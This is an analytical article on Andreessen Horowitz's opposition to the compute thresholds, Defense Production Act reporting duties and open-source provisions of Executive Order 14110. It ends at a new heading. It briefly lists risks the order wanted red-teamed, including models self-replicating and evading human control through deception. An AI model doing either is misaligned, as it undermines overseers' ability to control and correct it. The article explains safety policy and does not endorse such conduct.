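# Andreessen Horowitz's objections to the compute threshold and Defense Production Act basis of Executive Order 14110

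## What the 2023 order required and how a16z responded

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's main directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most of the order directed federal agencies to write guidelines, study risks and report back. Section 4.2 required companies developing the largest AI models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

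The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) became a prominent opponent of the order. Its partners argued that the order would burden startups, threaten AI models that anyone can download, and protect a few large companies from competition. Supporters replied that the order only required the largest laboratories to provide information. Much of the dispute concerns a few paragraphs of legal text.

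### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. The main requirement applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general models that could pose serious risks to security. A company could therefore owe a report before it had trained anything.

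These companies had to supply information "on an ongoing basis" about three matters. The first was any current or planned work on such a model, including the physical and digital security around its training. The second was the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the government wanted to know who owned them, who held them and how the company guarded them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things to find its weaknesses, and what the company had done about the problems.

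The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on a short list of dangers:

- helping people outside governments to develop or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them
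- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy or spread itself

The interim wording covered tests that a company "has conducted", so it required companies to disclose tests but not to run them. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, went further than the interim text by reporting that covered companies must perform safety tests and share the results before release. The interim text did not tie the reports to a release date either. The wording that was to apply once NIST had finished its guidance covered a model's performance in tests based on that guidance, which comes closer to assuming that tests take place.

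The order also required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This requirement could apply to a data center owner who never trained a model.

### Two totals and a speed

Three numbers determined who fell under these duties.

| Subject of the report | Trigger | What the number measures |
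|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | Total computation used in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Total computation used in training |
| A cluster in a single data center, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | Theoretical maximum speed |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Engineers call it a FLOP, or floating-point operation, when the numbers have a decimal point that can move. The order also counted whole-number operations. The first two triggers are compute thresholds, which are total amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The cluster trigger is a speed, measured in operations per second.

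A cluster exactly at the reporting trigger, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so actual times would be longer. A cluster too slow to meet the trigger could also reach 10^26 given enough weeks, but only the model would then trigger a report.

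Press accounts confused the total number of operations used to train a model with the speed of a machine. CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*. A machine that fast would be a million times faster than the order's threshold for computing clusters, and would complete the whole training total in one second. Fortune (2024) wrote in July that the order regulated who could operate supercomputers capable of certain speeds, which mistook a total for a speed and a duty to report for control over who may operate a machine. A reader who knew the order only from such descriptions would have good reason to be alarmed.

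Some of the vagueness was in the order itself, which did not specify a number format for the cluster trigger, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so the same cluster could fall above or below the threshold depending on which format its owner used. The publication guessed that the White House meant the 16-bit format that AI companies usually quote.

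All three numbers were also provisional. The order required the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The printed figures applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". Commerce could therefore raise the threshold as ordinary models grew, or lower it, without a new order or a vote in Congress. A senior administration official told CIO Dive that, as they understood it, the initial threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market".

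### Compulsory reports, with no cap, licence or ban

Governments can attach different consequences to a threshold. A cap forbids training a model beyond a certain size. A licence requires a developer to get permission first, which an official can refuse. A ban prohibits a kind of model or a use altogether. Under a reporting requirement, a developer must give the government certain information and may then continue.

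Section 4.2 required a company whose model passed 10^26 operations to inform the government. The company could go on training the model, selling it or giving it away without waiting for an answer, and the section gave Commerce no power to withhold approval.

Opponents kept returning to licensing partly because it was a real proposal at the time. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had told Congress that he supported licensing of AI by an independent government body, the Portland Press Herald reported in November 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also argued for licences, but the order adopted neither man's proposal.

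The order came closest to a prohibition in its provisions on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Commerce had to propose regulations requiring these companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model, with 10^26 operations again as part of the interim test. The companies would also have to cut off foreign resellers who refused to pass on the same information. Even this penalty was for withholding a report, and the authority for the rules came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act.

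Supporters sometimes made the order sound less strict than it was. Its text says that the Secretary "shall require" the reports. In a review a year after the signing, the Biden White House listed among its achievements that agencies had used DPA authorities "to require" developers to report. Yet a wire story that NDTV carried in June 2026 said the order "leaned heavily on voluntary commitments", though the same sentence mentioned the required sharing of test results.

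The mix-up probably comes from the voluntary public commitments that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had made to the administration before the order. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), the order went further by invoking the DPA "to compel" companies to share results. The reports were mandatory, but enforcement was an open question because Section 4.2 names no penalty of its own for noncompliance, so any penalty would have had to come from the DPA.

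### a16z and "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, is a venture capital firm. It buys stakes in young companies and earns its money when a few of them grow very large. It was an early investor in Facebook, Slack and Lyft. The firm's website lists AI among its focus areas. *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026), published there in August 2026, announced a larger fund for growing companies. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's most contentious investments, including AI companion apps and a company that promotes using AI to cheat in job interviews. Johnston also reports that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that raises and spends money on elections.

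The firm therefore had money at stake in how Washington treated AI startups. It also had ties to a large company, since Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, one of the few companies with the resources to train models at the scale the order addressed. These interests do not show that a16z's arguments were wrong, but they are a reason to check the arguments against the order's text.

The firm says it speaks for "Little Tech", which Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) define in *The Little Tech Agenda* as "tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents". They argue that dominant companies begin as startups, win, and then use politics to stop others from following them. They call the result regulatory capture, meaning laws and regulations that entrench established firms and block new ones. On this view, a large company's support for regulation is suspicious, and several large AI companies were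 welcoming regulation in 2023.

### From the letter to the rescission

a16z responded within days with an open letter to the Biden administration. *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2024), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, dates the letter to 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed the order. Academics, venture capital executives and heads of AI startups signed the letter. The Portland Press Herald identified a16z as the sender and said the signers included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI laboratory Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, told the newspaper that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

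A month later Casado took part in a Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he warned that licensing would lead to rules that large incumbents would exploit, and that limits on open-source AI would leave its future to a few corporations. He did not mention the compute threshold or the DPA. He was objecting to policies that other people were proposing, and the order contained no licensing scheme.

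Horowitz was more direct in an interview that Axios published on 6 February 2024, calling parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". He also objected that the FLOP threshold was too difficult to enforce. These complaints are in tension, because a rule that the government cannot enforce would do little to keep competitors out. They could both hold if honest startups complied while others ignored the rule, but the published interview does not include that argument. Horowitz also blamed his own side for being too little involved in "the first round", and said that the firm was preparing to make political donations.

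*The Little Tech Agenda* followed on 5 July 2024. It does not mention the order, the threshold or the DPA, though people often read it as part of the case against the order. Its passage on AI is one line in a list. Andreessen and Horowitz accuse regulators of using "brute force investigations, prosecutions, intimidation, and threats" against new industries such as blockchain, and add that agencies "are being green lit in real time" to do the same to AI. Nothing in section 4.2 of the order matches that description. Andreessen and Horowitz are much more specific about a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which they say would kill startups and the firms that fund them.

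Eleven days later, on 16 July 2024, the founders discussed the order by name in a podcast episode titled *Trump Vs. Biden*, in which they endorsed Trump for president (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). The episode's chapter list gives almost eleven of its ninety minutes to a "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI" (The Ben & Marc Show, 2024). The order required a report once the number of operations passed a threshold, but it did not limit them. Andreessen warned that the government was about to create a cartel. AI was only one of their three grievances, along with taxes and cryptocurrency, and Fortune quoted Andreessen calling the tax proposal "the final straw".

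Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order, and he did so within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. Its stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, not AI. Three days later, Trump made an argument much closer to a16z's in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), describing existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered innovation.

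The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to submit test results and a rule that Commerce had proposed both came to a halt on 20 January. Much of the order's other work was already finished. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told reporters that the agencies had written their studies and that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". The companies' reports had been confidential, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how the exchanges had worked. As a result, neither a16z nor the duty's supporters could cite a public record of what it had cost or what the government had learned.

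The firm has not softened its view. The description of an August 2025 episode, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), refers to past "executive orders that chilled innovation". On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order on testing advanced models, which made participation voluntary. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had contained reporting requirements resembling Biden's, and that the White House softened them before the signing.

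## Did the compute threshold burden startups?

Andreessen and Horowitz attacked the compute threshold in their podcast episode of 16 July 2024. Laid out as steps, their argument runs:

1. The order limits the number of mathematical operations a developer can use.
2. Startups will need more operations than that to compete.
3. Complying costs a startup far more, relative to its means, than it costs Google or Microsoft.
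4. The order will therefore leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.

Horowitz said Little Tech "will be snuffed out by this kind of regulation", as Lopatto reported in the Verge article *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Andreessen said the administration wanted to turn two or three companies into "permanent monopolies". Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* also quotes his warning of "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil-exporting countries that coordinate their production. The comparison of costs is only implicit in these remarks, but a16z made it explicit just over two weeks later in a letter about a California bill.

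Horowitz also complained that the officials believed only a few companies would ever field big models and had apparently "never heard of distillation". Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so the smaller model gains ability with less compute. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* transcribes his remarks.

The order's text required reports and did not limit operations. Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. A closer comparison would be a rule that anyone building such a car must tell the government. a16z's argument could still hold if "limits" were changed to "requires reports on", because reports cost money too. The threshold could hurt startups if many of them reached it and the paperwork was heavy.

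### How much computation 10^26 is

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a language model as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

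| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's smallest Llama 2 (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion active per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

A startup training a model the size of the small Llama model would have had to use about 1,200 times as much compute before it was required to report. Meta's largest model, released a week after the podcast, was also well below the threshold.

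A training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million to $280 million in chip time in 2024, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip that year, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the whole run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips. The going rate in 2024 was roughly $2 to $4 per chip-hour.

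a16z did not accept that such sums were beyond startups. Its letter went to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, a bill that combined the 10^26 figure with a training cost of $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that training costs at even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million. As evidence it pointed out that many startups, including several of its own, had raised well over that amount. This does not quite support the claim. A company spends what it raises on staff, on several models and on years of work, whereas the bill's figure applied to a single model.

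Still, a startup did cross the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that the first model in its data above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. xAI was less than two years old, and a16z was one of its investors. But it had also raised about $12 billion, and a company with that much funding is unlikely to be put out of business by having to report to the Commerce Department.

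Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a startup. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups rather than Big Tech. That is plausible only if OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups. By that definition, the threshold did apply largely to startups, but the cartel Andreessen warned about would also consist largely of startups.

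### "Only disclosure", and nobody above the line

The usual reply to a16z in 2024 was that the order required companies to report information and that no existing model was large enough to trigger the requirement. Lopatto made both points and attributed the second to Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Prabhakar was more cautious in The Verge's *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’* (2024), an interview recorded that June. She said "I am not aware that we've yet hit that threshold". She thought companies were just coming to that point, and said Commerce was still putting its guidelines in place. Asked what the government would learn from the reports, she said it would help to know which companies were pursuing more compute, since big advances might bring new risks.

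Even if no finished model was above the threshold, some companies already had to report to the government, because the order covered plans as well as models. On 26 January 2024, Commerce issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported that major AI developers and providers of computing power had responded. The order did demand only disclosure, as its supporters said, but they were wrong if they meant that it had no effect yet.

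### What the reports would have cost

Commerce proposed a permanent reporting system in a rule published on 11 September (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have to email its Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send questions about the model, its security and its test results. Companies would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that had stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

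The proposal kept the order's general compute threshold but left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey. It also narrowed the trigger for computing clusters by raising the required networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. At $500 an hour for a lawyer, each company would pay about $167,000 a year, or around 0.1% of the lowest estimate above for the cost of reaching 10^26. With only five companies, each would pay $500,000 a year, still less than 0.4% of that estimate.

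These figures are the main reason to doubt that the threshold would have created a cartel. a16z is right that a fixed legal cost burdens a small firm more than a large one. Its letter contrasts the "armies of lawyers" at large software companies with startups that must pay outside counsel. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who call reporting requirements "a competitive threat", add that some startups have no lawyer on staff. This is a good argument about rules that apply to everyone, but a weak one about a rule that applies only after a company has committed to spending nine figures on chips. Commerce expected to hear from at most 15 companies of any size, while a16z counted more than 5,000 new AI startups funded in the United States between 2013 and 2023.

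The letter also warned that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the disclosures less informative. That objection concerned a certificate that SB 1047 would have required developers to sign under penalty of perjury. The bill also provided for outside auditors and fines starting at 10% of a model's computing cost. The proposed federal rule contained none of these provisions, so a16z's estimate of SB 1047's burden does not directly apply to the order.

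Commerce's numbers also deserve some scepticism, because the notice does not show how the department arrived at 5,000 hours. Its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so the workload could have grown. Commerce certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses, which it defined partly by a maximum annual revenue of $47 million. An AI laboratory with billions in funding but hardly any sales could be small by that measure and still train a very large model.

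The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the reports as vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule contained no such standards. The wording hinted at further regulation, and anyone who already suspected that reporting was a first step towards requiring approval would have found it hard to ignore. That suspicion is about a later rule, though, so it is a separate complaint from the one about costs.

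The public had until 11 October to comment on the proposed rule. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Work on the rule stopped when Trump revoked the order in January, so there are no actual costs from the quarterly system to compare with the estimate.

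### A fixed number while models grow

a16z had a better argument than the one about cartels: 10^26 stays the same while chips improve and training runs get bigger. Its letter to Wiener cited growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year and recalled the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. Washington raised those limits repeatedly as computers improved. The precedent therefore supports a16z's claim that fixed limits go out of date, and also the government's claim that it can update them.

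The letter overstated its point when it said that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, exceeded SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The definition it quotes applied that threshold to the compute used in *fine-tuning*, meaning further training of a model that the bill already covered. The letter's figures were for each model's entire training, and the GPT-4 figure was only an estimate. They don't show how many fine-tuned models the bill would have covered.

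However, an April 2024 Epoch AI analysis, which both Commerce and a16z cited, found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. It suggested that thresholds for monitoring models might have to rise as well. At that growth rate, a developer starting from Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10^25 in July 2024 would pass 10^26 in about eight months. Grok-3 passed it seven months after Llama 3.1. A developer starting from the compute used for the small Llama 2 model would need about five years, even if it matched the pace of the richest laboratories.

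Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It thinks the true totals would be higher, because people document models less thoroughly once they fall behind the frontier. Some companies could develop several of these models, so fewer than 200 companies might have to file reports, but the models are unlikely to all come from the 15 or fewer well-resourced firms that Commerce had in mind.

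Commerce said it would update the threshold. It admitted that the number of companies covered would otherwise grow, and said that updates "may limit" the increase. To keep covering only the same leading group, it would have had to raise the threshold about fourfold every year. Ten months after the order, its proposed rule still used 10^26 and asked the public for comments. That was reasonable when hardly any model had reached the threshold, but startups still had to rely on Commerce's promise to update it. a16z made a similar complaint about SB 1047, which would have let a new state agency change the thresholds with no guarantee that it would spare startups.

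This objection would have justified an automatic increase in the threshold or an exemption for small companies, but it does not show that the threshold was harming startups in 2024.

### Compute as a measure of risk

The other serious objection is that compute is too weak an indicator of danger. Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, partly agreed. She told The Verge that people were having an "oversimplified conversation" that treated all progress as a matter of more data and more compute. She wanted to also consider the kind of data, such as biological or sensor data, and the system around the model, since a model that steers a car or a missile poses different risks from one that answers questions. The order's lower threshold for biological models partly addressed the kind of data, but its compute thresholds did not account for the system around the model.

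Ramaswamy and colleagues cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that other countries could catch up with the United States. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose main training run used about a thirtieth of the threshold. The rule would not have covered DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but an American company that trained an equally capable model as efficiently would also have had nothing to report.

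Distillation makes the same difficulty worse, because a small model can gain abilities from a larger model that someone else trained. Horowitz was right that this matters, but it also undermines his prediction about startups. If startups can compete by distilling larger models, they do not need to use 10^26 operations themselves, and the threshold does not apply to them. The proposed rule counted operations in a "training run" and did not say whether a company had to include the compute used to train the larger model. Requiring companies to include it would have brought many more small developers under the rule.

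Outsiders face a related problem when they try to count large models. Epoch AI looked for lesser-known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP partly by searching for benchmark scores that matched those of models known to be that large. This inference becomes less reliable as efficiency improves. Mandatory reports would have given the government the compute figures directly.

Despite these faults, compute has one advantage over tests of dangerous abilities. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so a compute threshold can give the government early notice. The threshold can also be less accurate when it triggers only a report. A developer whose harmless model exceeds it spends a few hundred hours on paperwork, whereas a licensing system might block the product. The opposite error is more troubling, since a dangerous model below the threshold produces no report. But fixing that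 would mean requiring more developers to report, which a16z did not want.

### Later laws and a16z's later position

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but divided the developers above it by revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. Those with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, also ended up combining 10^26 with a $500 million revenue test.

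The revenue test is a concession to a16z's point that compute alone does not separate startups from incumbents. A young laboratory with rich investors and few customers can cross 10^26 and still avoid the heaviest duties. In other respects, these laws require more than the order did, because large developers must publish material that the order would have kept confidential. There is no federal equivalent. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

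a16z's own position has moved a little. In March 2025 Ramaswamy and colleagues still wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone, and they listed reporting requirements among the burdens on Little Tech. In December 2025 the firm's proposals to Congress included a national transparency standard, under which developers would disclose basic facts about a model, such as who built it and what it is for. That is a much shorter list than the order's, which took in security measures and the results of safety tests.

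## Did the order threaten open-source AI?

a16z complained about cost, but its first public response to the order was mostly about open-source AI. In this dispute, "open source" usually refers to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The term is loose because developers of these models often don't release the training data and code.

### The letter to Biden

Several signatories of a16z's 3 November 2023 letter had a direct stake in open models. Arthur Mensch's company, Mistral, gave away the weights of its first model. Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta, which released the Llama models. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also name the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen as signatories.

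Colin McNamara, an engineer who says he also signed, published a summary the same day. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023) writes that the signatories objected that the order's broad definitions would stifle open-source development. They argued that openness makes flaws easier to find and fix, while closed models can hide them. They asked to keep talking to the administration about a competitive and secure AI industry. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* likewise says they welcomed a discussion of rules that would leave room for open source. Neither account mentions a demand that Biden withdraw the order.

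### A broad definition and a narrow trigger

The definition at issue is that of a "dual-use foundation model", in section 3(k) of the order. As printed in the Federal Register, it covers an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- it is "trained on broad data"
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels
- it has "at least tens of billions of parameters"
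- it is "applicable across a wide range of contexts"
- it shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy, or public health or safety

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

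The last condition is vague about what counts as "easily" and "high". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at a16z, read the definition most broadly. In *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (Sinofsky, 2023), he argued that even inferior language models could already do the listed things, so that "everything that exists already fits within these definitions". He overlooked the size condition, which excluded the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters. He also treated any help with a dangerous task as a high level of performance. Still, a developer with a 70-billion-parameter model could reasonably have wondered whether the definition applied.

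The reporting requirement did not yet affect open models, because an interim threshold of 10^26 operations applied until Commerce set its own conditions. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. It was large enough for the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its training compute was less than 1% of the threshold. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani noted in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that every open model released by then fell well below the threshold.

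The letter's complaint was therefore about what Commerce might do next. Commerce could have written conditions that followed the broad definition more closely and covered many open models. Instead, it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in its proposed rule.

### Reporting on weights that anyone can download

A reporting requirement can still affect open developers differently, even when everyone answers the same questions. A closed laboratory asked who holds a model's weights and how it protects them can describe its access controls. An open developer that has published the weights can only answer that anyone may have them and that nothing protects them. The order did not forbid that answer, but it is awkward to give to a government that has just described the model as a potential security risk.

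If testing reveals a dangerous ability, a closed developer can change the model on its own servers or withdraw it. An open developer cannot recall copies it has already released, and other people can train the safeguards away. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that a16z signed in support of open weights, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

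The government may therefore learn of a danger only after an open release, when nobody can undo it. That gives officials a reason to want the report earlier, and then to want the power to stop the release. This is the best argument for a16z's alarm, and it does not depend on misreading the order. *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* quotes a version of it from Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who helped found Google's AI laboratory, who warned of "reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source".

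Narayanan and colleagues shared some of the worry. They thought the government's register of large models might lead to licensing or to liability for harm that others do with a model. They wrote that serious enough liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights. But the order included neither, and on balance they considered it good news for openness. The order told agencies to promote competition in AI and to start a pilot program giving researchers access to computing resources.

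They also saw a gap in the reporting system. Fine-tuning a released model costs far less than training the original and can change its behavior a great deal, yet they read the order as not requiring the new version to be registered. The order's wording left some doubt about this, because it covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold without saying whether an earlier developer's computation counted.

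Suppose a company releases a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a startup fine-tunes it with another 10^22, less than 0.01% of the total. The startup is ten thousand times below the threshold if only its own operations count, but above it if the operations used to train the original model count too. In that case, every other small company that adapts the same model is also above the threshold.

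Under the second reading, startups would have faced the burden a16z predicted. The government would have gained little, since it would have received thousands of reports about the same original model. Commerce's 2024 proposal counted the operations in a training run, which supports the first reading, but a sentence in the order could have settled the question. California's SB 1047 did try to settle it, by setting a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning.

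### The claim that researchers had solved the "black box"

The letter's argument that open models are safer relied heavily on a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers can read open-source code line by line and spot a mistake. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, and AI models are called black boxes because people can't tell from reading those numbers why a model gave a particular answer.

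The signatories told Biden that the difficulty no longer existed because "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue ...". A month later, Casado told the Senate forum that advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". a16z also made the claim to the UK Parliament.

The statement was false, because researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had made some progress but could not explain how large models reach their answers. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was wrong, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

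Yudkowsky and Soares, fierce critics of the AI industry, collected the responses. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". When pressed, Casado acknowledged that the claim was not true. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither a16z nor any signatory contacted either government to correct it.

The error matters because the safety half of the letter depended on the claim. Without it, a16z could not say that publishing a model's weights lets the public verify that the model is safe. The weaker argument that open weights help people study models survives, though it falls short of the letter's "resolved". Yudkowsky and Soares give a good example. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. They found that parts of the model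 associated with dates and Bible verses were active when it answered, and when they suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Researchers outside Meta could do this because Meta had released the weights.

### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

Andreessen's most serious allegation is about private conversations with Biden officials in the spring of 2024, which he and Horowitz described on their podcast that July. By their account, they objected that AI was only mathematics and that the government could not ban mathematics. The officials, they said, replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear age and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI.

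Andreessen gave a fuller account in December 2024, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said officials had told him not to bother funding AI startups, because AI would belong to two or three large companies working closely with the government.

The remark about mathematics is in both versions, but the part about companies changed. In press reports of the July episode, Andreessen describes the administration as wanting a handful of "permanent monopolies". In December, he said officials had told him this outright. The two versions are compatible, since people sometimes leave things out when they first tell a story. But the second is a much more serious accusation, and he made it after an election in which he had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. The Free Press also disclosed that Andreessen and his wife had been small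 early investors in the outlet.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put information about nuclear weapons under government secrecy, so an official who said that Washington had once closed off parts of physics was broadly right. Sinofsky pointed to a closer precedent in encryption, a branch of applied mathematics whose software the government used to treat as a munition. An official could have mentioned such powers as a warning, a plan or a piece of history. Without minutes or a recording, readers can judge which was meant only from Andreessen's and Horowitz's memory of the tone.

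Later support for the story has not added evidence. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied "True" to a clip in which Andreessen called the Biden administration's plans "absolutely horrifying". According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. Those later jobs may be a reason to ask about the staff's motives, but Sacks was a private investor in 2024 and was not speaking as a witness to the meetings.

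The order did not classify AI research or limit the number of companies that could do it, both of which were part of the plan Andreessen described. Two weeks after the July episode, the administration announced a conclusion on open models that was close to what a16z had asked for.

### What the Commerce Department concluded

Section 4.6 of the order required the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and report to the president within 270 days. The order had not yet set a policy on open source, which makes it harder to see its approach as regulatory capture, as Horowitz called it in his interview with Axios (2024).

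The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department. In its February 2024 request for comments, NTIA wrote that the main concern was that anyone could obtain these models and fine-tune them with less and less compute, which created opportunities for people who wanted to do harm. In its final report, NTIA credited open weights with bringing in a wider range of developers, reducing a few large companies' control of the market, and letting people use a model without sharing their data.

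NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could already get from the internet. This finding also undercuts Sinofsky's claim that every existing model met the order's definition, at least for weapons.

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. The Associated Press headline, *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*, summarized it accurately, and O'Brien (2024) added "for now at least". NTIA judged that the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out forever. It wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act, and it recommended that agencies do their own research and build up the expertise for it.

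a16z could fairly say that "for now" offered little security to a company planning years ahead. But a government that means to wait for evidence needs some way of getting it, and reports on the largest models were one of the few it had. By opposing them, a16z was making it harder for officials to find out whether open models deserved the firm's confidence.

### From startups to an alliance with Microsoft

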